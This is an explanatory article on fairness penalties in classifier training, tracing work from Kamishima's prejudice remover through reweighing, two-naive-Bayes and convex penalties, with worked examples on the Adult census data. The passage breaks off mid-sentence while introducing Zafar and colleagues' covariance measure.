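# Fairness penalties in classifier training, from Kamishima's prejudice remover to Buyl and De Bie's optimal transport

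## What is a fairness penalty, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A fairness penalty, or fairness regulariser, is a term that developers add to a classifier's training objective to penalise unfairness as well as prediction errors. The term grows as the classifier's outputs depend more on a sensitive attribute, a feature such as sex or race that should not affect decisions about people. The idea comes from data mining, where researchers noticed around 2008 that programs trained on past lending or hiring records could reproduce the bias in those records, even when the programs weren't given the sensitive attribute. *Fairness-Aware Learning* (Kamishima and Akaho, 2011) proposed one of the earliest fairness penalties, the prejudice remover.

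### Loss plus weight times penalty

A classifier turns a person's features, such as age and education, into a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. Kamishima and Akaho added their penalty to logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and maps the sum z to a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training the model means finding good coefficients.

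"Good" usually means a low log loss. If the true label is yes and the model's score is p, the loss for that person is −ln p. If the true label is no, it is −ln(1 − p). A score of 0.9 for a true yes costs about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. Minimising log loss alone can produce very large coefficients that fit quirks of the training sample, and practitioners commonly guard against this by adding the sum of the squared coefficients, times a constant, to the loss. This is L2 regularisation, and it has nothing to do with fairness. A fairness penalty goes into the same place in the formula. In the version that Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, set out, training minimises

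log loss + η × R + (λ/2) × (sum of squared coefficients)

where R measures unfairness and η is the penalty weight. At η = 0 the result is ordinary logistic regression. To see what the weight does, leave the L2 term aside and suppose that one set of coefficients has a log loss of 30 and a penalty of 4, while another has a log loss of 33 and a penalty of 1. With η = 0.5 the totals are 32 and 33.5, and the first set wins. With η = 2 they are 38 and 35, and the second does. The data cannot settle which η is right, because that depends on how much accuracy the user will give up for how much fairness.

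The penalty R tends to be computed from the classifier's scores rather than its decisions. A decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so a tiny change in the coefficients usually changes no decision, which gives a solver that works by small improvements no direction in which to adjust them. Scores change smoothly, which avoids this problem. A penalty computed from scores is a surrogate, an easily optimised stand-in for the measure that the user cares about.

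### What counts as unfair?

Suppose a bank's classifier has decided on loan applications from ten men and ten women, and we know which of them would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 6 | 3 |
| Would repay, refused | 2 | 1 |
| Would not repay, approved | 1 | 1 |
| Would not repay, refused | 1 | 5 |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. Here the bank approves seven out of ten men and four out of ten women, so it doesn't meet this requirement. The Calders-Verwer score, named after the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, measures the size of the gap. It is the advantaged group's positive-decision rate minus the protected group's, or 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

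Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which here means that men and women who would repay are equally likely to get the loan. Six of the eight men who would repay get it, as do three of the four such women. Both rates are 75%, so the classifier passes this test, though it failed the first. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, as the formulas in *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) show. The bank lends to one of the two men who would not repay (50%) and one of the six such women (17%), so the classifier fails equalised odds.

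These requirements can conflict. If the bank approved two more women who would not repay, both groups would have a false positive rate of 50% and equalised odds would hold. The approval rate would then be six in ten for women and seven in ten for men, leaving a Calders-Verwer score of 0.1. Approving a seventh woman would remove that gap but break equalised odds again. Because eight of the men would repay and only four of the women would, no set of approvals for the women can meet both requirements while the decisions about the men stay the same.

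Which requirement makes sense depends largely on whether one trusts the labels. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, note that requiring decisions to be independent of the sensitive attribute assumes that the training labels may be unfair, whereas other conditions take the labels as fair. Whether somebody repaid a loan is at least a fact about that person. But if the label records whether a manager chose to hire somebody, a classifier with equal true positive rates can reproduce the manager's prejudice.

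Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Boulitsakis-Logothetis, 2022) summarises this as requiring that the likelihood of a good outcome for any two people differ by no more than the distance between them. The hard part is choosing how to measure that distance. The table above can't be used to test individual fairness because it doesn't show how similar any two applicants are. Group measures don't consider this similarity at all, so the bank could reach demographic parity by approving three more women chosen at random.

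### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data before training is not enough, although it is the obvious remedy. The standard demonstration uses Adult, a set of US census records in the public machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine. Adult became a routine test for fair classifiers, despite later criticism of the data. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) describes its 48,842 records, 32,650 for men and 16,192 for women. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from features such as age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. About 30% of the men and only 11% of the women earn that much, which gives a Calders-Verwer score of 0.19 before training.

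Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier on these data. Naive Bayes counts how common each feature value is among high earners and among low earners, then multiplies the resulting probabilities as though the features were unrelated within each group. The Calders-Verwer score of its predictions was about 0.34. When they left sex out of the training data, the score fell only to 0.28, still well above the gap in the census records.

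Deleting the sex column achieved so little because other columns are correlated with sex. Adult has a field for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife", so a model can often infer sex from it. Less obvious clues, such as occupation, also carry some of the information. Calders and his co-authors call the result the redlining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods with large minority populations and denying services there. A lender that redlines doesn't need to ask an applicant's race, because it can use the address instead.

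Naive Bayes made the gap larger than it was in the data, which Kamishima and colleagues attribute to a general preference for simple patterns. High-earning women are rare in the data, they argue, and classifiers tend to discard rare patterns when they generalise. Their experiments only partly support this explanation. On a 16,281-record portion of Adult, naive Bayes scored 0.332 with sex included and 0.267 without it, close to the earlier figures, but logistic regression scored 0.189 with sex and 0.184 without. A general preference for simple patterns should have made logistic regression widen the gap too. A more likely cause is the "naive" assumption, which leads the model to count overlapping evidence (female, unmarried, not a husband) several times.

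For logistic regression, deleting sex had almost no effect. A year earlier, Kamishima and Akaho had reported a score of −0.031 without sex, which would have meant that deletion solved the problem for this model. The 2012 paper does not explain the change. The later number is easier to believe because Kamiran and colleagues found much the same with decision trees. An ordinary tree that did not use sex when making predictions still had a gap of 16.65 percentage points.

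Deleting the sensitive attribute from a model's inputs secures conditional independence, but demographic parity requires unconditional independence. Suppose a feature X influences both the outcome Y and the sensitive attribute S, so that Y equals X plus some noise and S equals X plus some unrelated noise. Once X is known, S carries no further information about Y, so a model can drop S without losing anything. Across the whole population, however, Y and S are still correlated because both depend on X. To remove this overall association, the model has to use X differently.

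Some laws also prohibit more than explicit use of the attribute. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, cite Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which covers unfavourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally belongs to people of one sex. On their reading, a company could not comply with that act merely by deleting the sex column from its data.

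### From discriminatory rules to fair classifiers

Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, at the University of Pisa, turned this into a research problem in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). They looked for discrimination in records of past decisions by extracting rules of the form "if these features, then this outcome". Each rule has a confidence, the share of cases with those features that have that outcome. Their test compares a rule's confidence with and without a sensitive condition, and flags the rule if the ratio reaches a threshold, α, that the analyst sets.

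Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, illustrate the test with made-up figures for New York. In their example, 25% of the city's residents have a bad credit rating, but 75% of its black residents do. The ratio is 3, so an analyst who had set α at 3 would flag the rule. If the records had no race column, the analyst might see only that 95% of people in ZIP code 10451 have a bad rating. But census data show that 80% of the people there are black. Of every 100 residents in that ZIP code, only five avoid a bad rating. Even if all five are black, 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating, or about 94%, which is about 3.7 times the city's rate. The analyst can therefore detect redlining by combining an apparently neutral rule about ZIP codes with a public statistic.

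That method audits past decisions but does not produce a classifier that will make better ones. Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy took up that problem at Eindhoven. In a 2009 workshop paper they treated it as learning under an independence constraint, where the predictions should be as accurate as possible while remaining unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Kamiran and Calders later proved that the two aims conflict whenever the labels contain a gap. For a classifier that starts out reproducing every label, each percentage point taken off the Calders-Verwer score lowers accuracy by at least one percentage point times the smaller group's share of the population. Women make up about a third of Adult, so closing its gap of 19.45 points lowers accuracy by at least 6.4 points. This loss is less serious than it looks, since accuracy here means agreement with labels that may be biased,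 and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on it is debatable in that case.

The methods that followed intervene at different stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the finished model or its outputs. A fairness penalty is a form of in-processing.

Reweighing, which the 2009 paper introduced, is a pre-processing method. Suppose the twenty people in the loan table are the training data. Half of them are women and 60% would repay, so if sex and repayment were unrelated, 30% of the twenty would be women who repay. Only 20% are, so reweighing gives each of these women a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Similarly, men who repay get 0.75, women who do not repay get 0.67, and men who do not repay get 2. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 60%, and an ordinary learner can train on the weighted data. A blunter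 alternative, massaging, changes the labels. Here it would mark two non-repaying women as repayers and two repaying men as non-repayers, picking the cases about which a preliminary classifier was least certain. Either method works with many kinds of classifier, but Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the cleaned data may still show the bias.

Calders and Verwer worked on the model. Their 2010 paper, which won a Test of Time Award ten years later according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), compared three ways of altering naive Bayes. The most successful was two-naive-Bayes, so named because it amounts to training one naive Bayes classifier on the men and another on the women. Besides the feature probabilities, the combined model contains four counts: men and women with high incomes, and men and women with low ones. After training, a routine adjusts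 only these counts, in a loop:

1. Compute the Calders-Verwer score of the current predictions, and stop if it has reached zero.
2. If the model predicts fewer high incomes than the training data contain, shift a small amount from the count of low-earning women to that of high-earning women.
3. Otherwise, shift a small amount from the count of high-earning men to that of low-earning men.
4. Recalculate the probabilities and start again.

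Choosing between steps 2 and 3 keeps the total number of positive predictions roughly where it was. In the 2012 tests by Kamishima and colleagues, who had to modify the routine slightly because the original could fail to stop, the method reached a Calders-Verwer score of −0.002 with an accuracy of 81.3%, against 82.6% for naive Bayes without sex as a feature. That is a very good result for such a simple procedure. But the adjustment multiplies every woman's odds by the same factor, whatever her other features, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for women. It also requires the model to know each person's sex when it makes a decision. Kamiran and Calders object to this in general because they regard it as contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions independent of it, and they warn that a decision-maker may have to answer for the "reverse discrimination" in court.

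Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, moved the constraint into training and came closest to the later idea of a penalty. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, and an ordinary learner chooses at each point the question that best separates the positive cases from the negative ones. A common measure is the Gini index, which is 0 for a group with only one label and 0.5 for an even mix. For the twenty loan applicants the index is 0.48. Splitting them by sex lowers the average to 0.40, so an ordinary learner would find the question somewhat useful. The new learner also measures how well each question separates men from women. Splitting by sex lowers that second index from 0.5 to 0, the largest drop possible. If the learner subtracts the second drop from the first, the question scores 0.08 − 0.50 = −0.42, and the learner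 will choose a different one.

Kamiran and colleagues report that changing the choice of questions did not, by itself, significantly reduce the gap on the Adult dataset. They called this surprising and left the reasons open. A post-processing step brought the gap to zero at a reasonably high accuracy. It relabels some of the tree's final groups, picking those where a change of label removes the most discrimination for the least loss of accuracy. Training on pre-processed data also helped, cutting the gap from 16.65 to 3.32 points while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.4%.

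By 2011 there were working methods, but those that altered a model or its training were each tied to a particular algorithm. Two-naive-Bayes worked only with naive Bayes, for example, and relabelling end groups worked only with decision trees. The Eindhoven group admitted that every new kind of classifier would need a new procedure. Kamishima's group saw regularisation as a way round this, because any model trained by minimising a loss can take an extra term. They presented their term as suitable for any classifier that directly models the probability of a label given the features, with logistic regression as the first case.

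Kamishima and Akaho also changed the name of the field. Earlier work had used the term "discrimination-aware" for mining and classification. They chose "fairness-aware", partly because "discrimination" already had a technical meaning in machine learning, where classifiers discriminate between classes. They also had wider uses in mind. A company that has collected customer data only for making recommendations may be bound by contract to keep those data from influencing anything else, and the same mathematics could enforce that. The 2012 paper adds the example of the writer Eli Pariser, who complained that Facebook let political conviction skew its friend suggestions without his permission. In such cases S can be any information that should not influence the output, whether or not it is a legally protected trait.

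## How does the prejudice remover work, and what did its first tests show?

The prejudice remover measures unfairness as the mutual information between a classifier's decisions and the sensitive attribute, which is zero only when the two are independent. Kamishima's group published it three times in 2011 and 2012. Kamishima and Akaho presented the first version at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, along with a second penalty, the unfairness hater. They then presented a paper with Jun Sakuma at a workshop on privacy in data mining. In 2012 Kamishima and colleagues dropped the unfairness hater and fixed an approximation that had made the first version unreliable.

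The idea suited the privacy workshop because privacy researchers were already using mutual information to measure how much public data reveal about private records. Kamishima's group applied the same measure to decisions, which can similarly reveal a person's sex or race.

### Three causes of unfairness

Kamishima and Akaho thought that a classifier could become unfair for at least three reasons: prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy. Prejudice in their sense has nothing to do with anybody's attitudes. It means statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute, and they divided it into three kinds:

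- Direct prejudice is the use of the sensitive attribute itself in the model. Deleting the attribute removes it.
- Indirect prejudice is dependence between the decisions and the sensitive attribute, which can persist after the deletion. The redlining effect is an example.
- Latent prejudice is dependence between the sensitive attribute and the other features, even if the decisions are independent of it.

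To illustrate latent prejudice, Kamishima and colleagues take two unrelated quantities, X1, which influences the outcome, and X2, which influences the sensitive attribute. A model that receives both can base its decisions on X1 alone. Those decisions will be independent of the sensitive attribute, but the model's training still uses data that contain traces of it, which some rule or contract might forbid. The example has a flaw, because in the paper's formula the model receives only the sum X1 + X2. Any prediction from that sum depends partly on X2, so the decisions would depend on the sensitive attribute after all. The flaw matters little, since Kamishima and colleagues set latent prejudice aside on the grounds that few laws require its removal.

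Underestimation comes from having too little data. A classifier that would be fair with unlimited training data can still treat a small group worse than the training records do. Kamishima and his coauthors remark that eventual convergence may be enough mathematically but may not be enough socially. Their underestimation index uses the Hellinger distance to compare how often each combination of decision and sensitive attribute occurs in the predictions and in the training data. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

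Negative legacy is unfairness in the training data. If a bank has refused minority applicants without assessing them, its records will contain too few minority applicants. If it has assessed them and wrongly turned them down, the labels will be wrong. The authors consider wrong labels a serious problem because they are hard to detect and correct. A small set of cases with fair labels might help, if one were available.

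The prejudice remover targets only indirect prejudice.

### From mutual information to a penalty

For a decision y and a sensitive attribute s, the mutual information is

sum over all y and s of P(y, s) × ln [P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s))]

The fraction compares how common a combination of decision and attribute is with how common it would be if the two were unrelated. Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, and a classifier approves 30% of the men and 10% of the women. It approves 20% overall, so if approval were unrelated to sex, approved men would make up 10% of all applicants, but they make up 15%.

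| | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, approved | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| Women, approved | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 |
| Men, refused | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.047 |
| Women, refused | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.053 |

The contributions add up to about 0.032 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Kamishima and colleagues call this sum the prejudice index. They report results using a normalised version, between 0 and 1, which divides the index by the geometric mean of the two variables' entropies. A variable's entropy measures how uncertain it is before the other variable is known. Here the entropies are 0.500 for the decision and 0.693 for sex, so the normalised index is about 0.055.

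Mutual information shrinks faster than the gap in approval rates. With rates of 25% and 15%, the Calders-Verwer score falls by half, but the mutual information falls to a quarter of its earlier value, at 0.008. A penalty based on mutual information therefore pushes much harder against large gaps than against small ones.

The authors replace decisions with scores so that a solver can minimise the index. A man with a score of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of an approved man and three tenths of a refused one. The sum over the four combinations then becomes a sum over the people in the training data, each contributing according to their score. The fraction inside the logarithm also simplifies to P(y | s) / P(y), where P(y | s) is the probability of the decision within a group, because P(y, s) equals P(y | s) × P(s) and P(s) cancels.

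The remaining difficulty is P(y | s). To calculate it exactly, one would have to integrate the model's score over every possible combination of features, weighted by how common each combination is in the group. That is expensive when there are many features. Kamishima and colleagues instead take the average score of the group's members in the training data, and for P(y) they take the average over everybody. The finished penalty is

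R = sum over people i and decisions y of M(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) × ln [group average for y / overall average for y]

where M(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to decision y for person i. The formula leaves out the division by the number of people, so with 10,000 applicants the example above gives a penalty of about 320 rather than 0.032. That puts it on the same footing as the log loss, which is also a sum over people.

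Each group's scores add up to its average score times its size, so R depends only on the group averages. R can therefore be zero even when decisions differ between the groups, a weakness that Kamishima and colleagues later identified themselves.

The same example shows how the penalty weight works. A model that knew only the applicants' sex would minimise its log loss by giving every man a score of 0.3 and every woman 0.1, if those were the true repayment rates. Its average log loss would be 0.468. If it gave everybody 0.2, the loss would rise to 0.500 and the penalty would vanish. The increase of 0.032 is exactly the mutual information, so the two models have the same total of loss and weighted penalty at a weight of 1, and the equal scores have the lower total at any higher weight. Real data usually require larger weights, because a feature such as occupation helps predict income among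 people of the same sex as well as being correlated with sex, so giving it up raises the loss more.

In the 2012 version each group has its own coefficients. A man's features go into one logistic regression and a woman's into another, each with its own intercept (the constant that the model adds before applying the S-curve). With the log loss written out, the objective is

−(sum of ln M(yᵢ | xᵢ, sᵢ)) + η × R + (λ/2) × (sum of squared coefficients in all groups)

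where yᵢ is person i's true label. Only the penalty connects the groups, so at η = 0 the method just fits a separate model to each. The paper gives this objective twice, first in general form and then for logistic regression, and the second version lacks the minus sign at the front. Minimising it as printed would reward the model for being wrong. The general form and the 2011 paper both have the sign, so this is a misprint, though one that matters to anybody who writes code from the final formula.

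Training starts from ordinary logistic regressions fitted to each group. A conjugate gradient solver, which uses the slope of the objective to choose each step, then adjusts the coefficients. The user has to know a new applicant's sex to score them, because it determines which coefficients apply. By the authors' own definition, the model therefore still has direct prejudice, and Kamiran and Calders's objection to using the attribute in decisions applies to it as much as to two-naive-Bayes.

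### What went wrong in the first version

The 2011 prejudice remover had one set of coefficients for everyone, plus a coefficient for the sensitive attribute. Kamishima and Akaho approximated P(y | s) by averaging the features of each group and calculating the model's score for that average, which requires one evaluation of the model per group.

The shortcut fails because the S-curve is not a straight line. For example, suppose the coefficients give the two people in one group sums of 0 and −6. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.002, which average 0.25, but the average person in the group has a sum of −3 and a score of only 0.05. In a second group of two, both people have sums of −3, so the average score is 0.05. The shortcut gives 0.05 for both groups and so detects no unfairness, although the first group's average score is five times the second's.

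The results on Adult were erratic. With a weight of 1, the penalty cut the Calders-Verwer score from 0.188 to 0.110 at an accuracy of 84.3%, which looks better than anything the corrected version later achieved at that accuracy. But at a weight of 2 the score jumped to 0.444, more than twice what it was without a penalty. At 10 it was −0.297, so the model now favoured women, and accuracy had fallen to 58.8%. Kamishima and Akaho suspected numerical instability and were still investigating. A year later the group reported that the shortcut had given poor approximations, and replaced it with the averages of actual scores.

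The unfairness hater did worse. Kamishima and Akaho designed it partly because the first prejudice remover was only approximate and needed a model whose coefficients could be split into those for the sensitive attribute and those for everything else. The new penalty pushes the model being trained away from a deliberately unfair predictor that uses only the sensitive attribute. It measures the distance between them by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and has no upper limit.

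This penalty can cancel the log loss. If 30% of the men in the data have positive labels, the unfair predictor gives every man a score of 0.3. For a model that gives every man the same score p, the penalty per man is 0.3 × ln p + 0.7 × ln(1 − p), apart from a constant. The average log loss for these men is the same expression with the opposite sign, so the two cancel at a weight of 1. At any higher weight, the total falls without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, unless the L2 term prevents it. Kamishima and Akaho found that weights above 1 produced classifiers that gave everybody the same label. Even at a weight of 1, accuracy was 69.6% and the Calders-Verwer score had risen to 0.400.

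### Results on Adult

Kamishima and colleagues tested the corrected penalty on the same 16,281 census records. They set λ to 1 and used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalised prejudice index | Calders-Verwer score |
|---|---|---|---|
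| Logistic regression with sex | 85.1% | 0.0521 | 0.189 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 0.0491 | 0.184 |
| Prejudice remover, weight 5 | 84.2% | 0.0424 | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, weight 15 | 80.1% | 0.0238 | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, weight 30 | 76.9% | 0.0168 | 0.010 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 81.3% | 0.000004 | −0.002 |

The penalty now worked in the intended direction, and a user could trade accuracy for a smaller gap by raising the weight. But the trade was poor compared with two-naive-Bayes, which was more accurate than the prejudice remover at weight 15 and left a normalised index several thousand times smaller. The prejudice remover was more accurate only at low weights, where it left most of the gap in place.

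The authors also divided the prejudice index by the mutual information between predictions and true labels, to show how much each method's predictions depended on sex per unit of useful information. Lower ratios are better. Logistic regression without sex scored 0.199. The prejudice remover did best at weight 15, scoring 0.162, but at weight 30 it scored 0.394, much worse than with no penalty. Two-naive-Bayes scored 0.00002. The authors acknowledge that their method was less efficient.

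The table also suggests that the gap narrowed as the models labelled fewer men and fewer women as high earners. A gap of a given size carries more information about sex when positive predictions are rare, so the last two columns together give a rough estimate of the share of each sex that a model labelled as high earners. For ordinary logistic regression with sex, the shares are about 26% of the men and 7% of the women. They fall to 19% and 5% at weight 5, and to 6% and 1% at weight 15. The underestimation index rose from 0.040 to 0.212 between the first and last of these models, which is consistent with these estimates.

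In the census records, 30% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. The penalty narrowed the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions by lowering both, with men's higher rate falling by more. In relative terms, women fell further behind. A man was less than four times as likely as a woman to get a positive prediction under ordinary logistic regression, and more than five times as likely at weight 15. The 76.9% accuracy at weight 30 is barely better than the 76% or so from labelling everyone a low earner.

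The penalty doesn't require this outcome. Two-naive-Bayes closed the gap without cutting the total number of positive predictions much. The prejudice remover could have done something similar, since each group has its own intercept and raising the women's intercept raises all their scores. Its much worse result suggests that the solver found a poor solution, although the published figures aren't enough to prove it.

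Later results point the same way. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with a mutual-information penalty as one of their baselines. Averaged over ten runs on Adult, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 16.5 percentage points to 0.7, the smallest gap among the five penalties they compared. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8%, the lowest of the five. On ACS-I, another income dataset, the gap between men and women fell from 10.3 points to 0.4, and accuracy fell by two points. A mutual-information penalty can evidently bring the gap close to zero when training goes well, but both the model and the solver differ from those of 2012, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

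In the same tests on Adult, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 8.4 points to about 12.5, so the network moved further from equal opportunity as it approached demographic parity. The 2012 measures could not have revealed this. For race on the same data, both the true positive gap and the parity gap shrank. Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty became abruptly less effective when they tuned it for more accuracy. On Adult, the parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed about 82%.

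### Does the model ignore the biased feature?

Kamishima and colleagues preferred their method despite the Adult results because two-naive-Bayes adjusts the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, whereas a penalty can in principle change how much each feature counts. In credit scoring, they argue, two-naive-Bayes would raise the scores of all members of a disadvantaged group equally, while the prejudice remover could take into account differences in their ability to repay. They concede that if the members are all about equally able to repay, the prejudice remover has no such advantage and can reduce prejudice only by losing accuracy.

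To demonstrate the difference, they made up a dataset of 20,000 people. Each person has a random number ε, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a sensitive attribute S of 0 or 1, chosen at random. The first feature, a, is ε. The second, b, is ε + 1 for people with S = 1 and ε − 1 for people with S = 0. The label is positive when a + b is at least zero, which happens for about 69% of the people with S = 1 and 31% of the others. The two features are equally useful for predicting the label, but only b depends on the sensitive attribute.

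On these data the prejudice remover came much closer to two-naive-Bayes in removing dependence. The authors then printed the coefficients.

| | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0, S = 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.03 |
| Weight 0, S = 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.06 |
| Weight 150, S = 0 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 |
| Weight 150, S = 1 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 |

Kamishima and his colleagues note that at a penalty weight of 150, the coefficients of b are smaller in absolute value than those of a. They conclude that the method puts less weight on features that depend on the sensitive attribute.

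The numbers don't support that reading. The coefficients of b are only about 4% smaller than those of a, and they are nearly five times as large as they were without the penalty. A model that ignored b would give it a coefficient near zero. Putting the definitions of the features into the formula shows what the model computes. For people with S = 0, the sum that goes into the S-curve is

55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6

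and for people with S = 1 it is

56.1ε − 54.1(ε + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0ε − 0.5

Both are roughly 2ε − 0.5, so people with the same ε get almost the same score whichever group they belong to. The outcome is fair by the standard of demographic parity, since about 40% of each group get a positive decision. About 81% of the decisions agree with the labels. But this result depends largely on the intercepts. The large negative coefficient of b pushes the two groups' scores about 107 points apart, and the intercepts offset this by differing by 107 in the opposite direction.

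Because both features contain the same ε, the coefficients are also largely arbitrary. b equals a plus 1 in one group and a minus 1 in the other, so within either group it adds nothing to a and an intercept. For S = 0, coefficients of 1.15 for each feature and an intercept of 0.55 give exactly the same scores as the printed coefficients. For S = 1, coefficients of 1 for each feature and an intercept of −1.5 do the same. Written this way, the model weights the two features equally and has a different cutoff for each group, which is much the same as what two-naive-Bayes does, so the experiment can't distinguish the two strategies. A better test would have given each feature its own random component, so that a model could benefit from weighting a more heavily than b.

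The alternative coefficients also reveal a problem with the solver. They give the same scores, so the log loss and the fairness penalty don't change, but the L2 term drops from about 8,800 to less than 4 if λ was 1, as in the Adult tests. The L2 term falls all the way along a gradual move from the printed coefficients to the small ones. So with any positive λ, the printed solution is not even a local minimum (a point from which no small step improves the objective). The solver seems to have stopped before reaching one.

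### The limits that the authors admitted

Kamishima and colleagues found that results on the synthetic data became unstable above a weight of 200, which they attributed to the objective's many local minima at large weights. Ordinary logistic regression avoids this problem because its objective is convex, so any minimum a solver finds is the best one. Adding the mutual information makes the objective non-convex. The result can then depend on where the solver starts, and a user who gets a bad classifier can't easily tell whether the weight was wrong or the solver got stuck in a poor local minimum. They planned to try other measures of independence, such as kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers that signal-processing researchers use to separate mixed signals.

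They also said that the method could not directly handle a sensitive attribute that is continuous or has many possible values. For every group, the penalty needs an average score and the model needs a set of coefficients. Grouping people by age in years would leave some groups with very few members, and grouping them by income to the nearest dollar would leave most groups with one or none. The same difficulty arises when a user combines several attributes. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) extended the mutual-information penalty to combinations such as race, sex and relationship status, but they still estimate it by counting, and every batch of training data must include enough people from each subgroup.

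## What did convex penalties gain, and what did they give up?

With a convex penalty, a standard solver is guaranteed to find the best coefficients. The prejudice remover had no such guarantee. To get it, most researchers penalised differences in linear scores instead of differences in predicted probabilities. A linear score is the weighted sum of a person's features that logistic regression turns into a probability using an S-curve. The score is one step further from the yes-or-no decision than the probability is, so it is a looser surrogate for that decision.

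### Why the S-curve causes trouble

If an objective is convex, its value halfway between two settings of the coefficients is never higher than the average of its values at those settings. Suppose a model has one feature, one coefficient w and no intercept. The feature is 3 for a man and 1 for a woman, so their linear scores are 3w and w.

| w | Man's probability | Woman's probability | Gap in probabilities | Gap in linear scores |
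|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.117 | 4 |

A penalty on the gap in probabilities is not convex, because the gap at w = 1 is 0.222, more than the 0.058 average of the gaps at 0 and 2. A solver that starts at w = 0.5 can shrink the gap by lowering w until both people get 0.5, while one that starts at w = 1 can shrink it by raising w until both get nearly 1. The gap in linear scores is 2w, and both its absolute value and its square are convex. Log loss is also convex, so adding either penalty to it gives a convex objective.

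### The first convex versions

Linear regression has no S-curve, so it avoids the problem. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) derived formulas for the linear models that minimize squared error while giving two groups the same average prediction, or the same average residual (the difference between the true value and the prediction). Either requirement is a linear equation in the coefficients. They also set aside the part of a gap between groups that explanatory attributes justify, using propensity modelling, which estimates from those attributes how likely a person is to belong to a group.

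Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015) pointed out in *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound* that the prejudice remover and competing methods had non-convex objectives, and that nobody had shown their fairness would hold for people outside the training data. Their measure, neutrality risk, compares a classifier's decisions with a second model's predictions of the sensitive attribute, because an employer, for example, may not have recorded the attribute itself. The risk is the absolute difference between the share of people for whom the two outputs agree and the share for whom they disagree.

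To make the penalty convex, Fukuchi and Sakuma replaced each share with an average of hinge functions. If v is +1 for men and −1 for women, and f is a person's linear score, the two hinges are max(0, 1 − vf) and max(0, 1 + vf). The penalty is the larger of the two averages. They proved that with a penalty weight of η, the training penalty is at most 1/η above its value for a model that scores everybody 0. They also bounded how much larger the penalty could be on new data, and this bound shrinks as the sample grows.

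The convex version also penalises confidence. If a man and a woman both have a linear score of 3, and another man and woman both have −3, the decisions are perfectly neutral, but the penalty is 2. If the model gave all four a score of 0, the penalty would be 1, its lowest possible value.

The neutrality risk has a more serious flaw when the groups differ in size. On Adult, where about two thirds of the people are men, a classifier that reproduced the income labels exactly would keep the labels' 19-point gap between men and women. But its decisions would agree with sex for 49.7% of people and disagree for 50.3%, so it would count as almost perfectly neutral. A classifier that gave 24% of each sex a positive decision would satisfy demographic parity but have a risk of 0.17. This probably explains why two-naive-Bayes, which was built for demographic parity, looked less neutral than the other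 methods when Fukuchi and Sakuma tested it on Adult. Their own classifier ranked people most accurately on nearly all of the four datasets. They attributed this to its being a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, so the tests provide little evidence about the penalty itself.

### Covariance with the decision boundary

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, which they first posted in 2015, proposed a simpler measure that became much better known. They wanted classifiers to satisfy a version of the 80% rule, a guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. The bank that approved four in ten women and seven in ten men would fail, with a ratio of 57%. Because this ratio is hard to optimise directly, they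 used the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the linear score:

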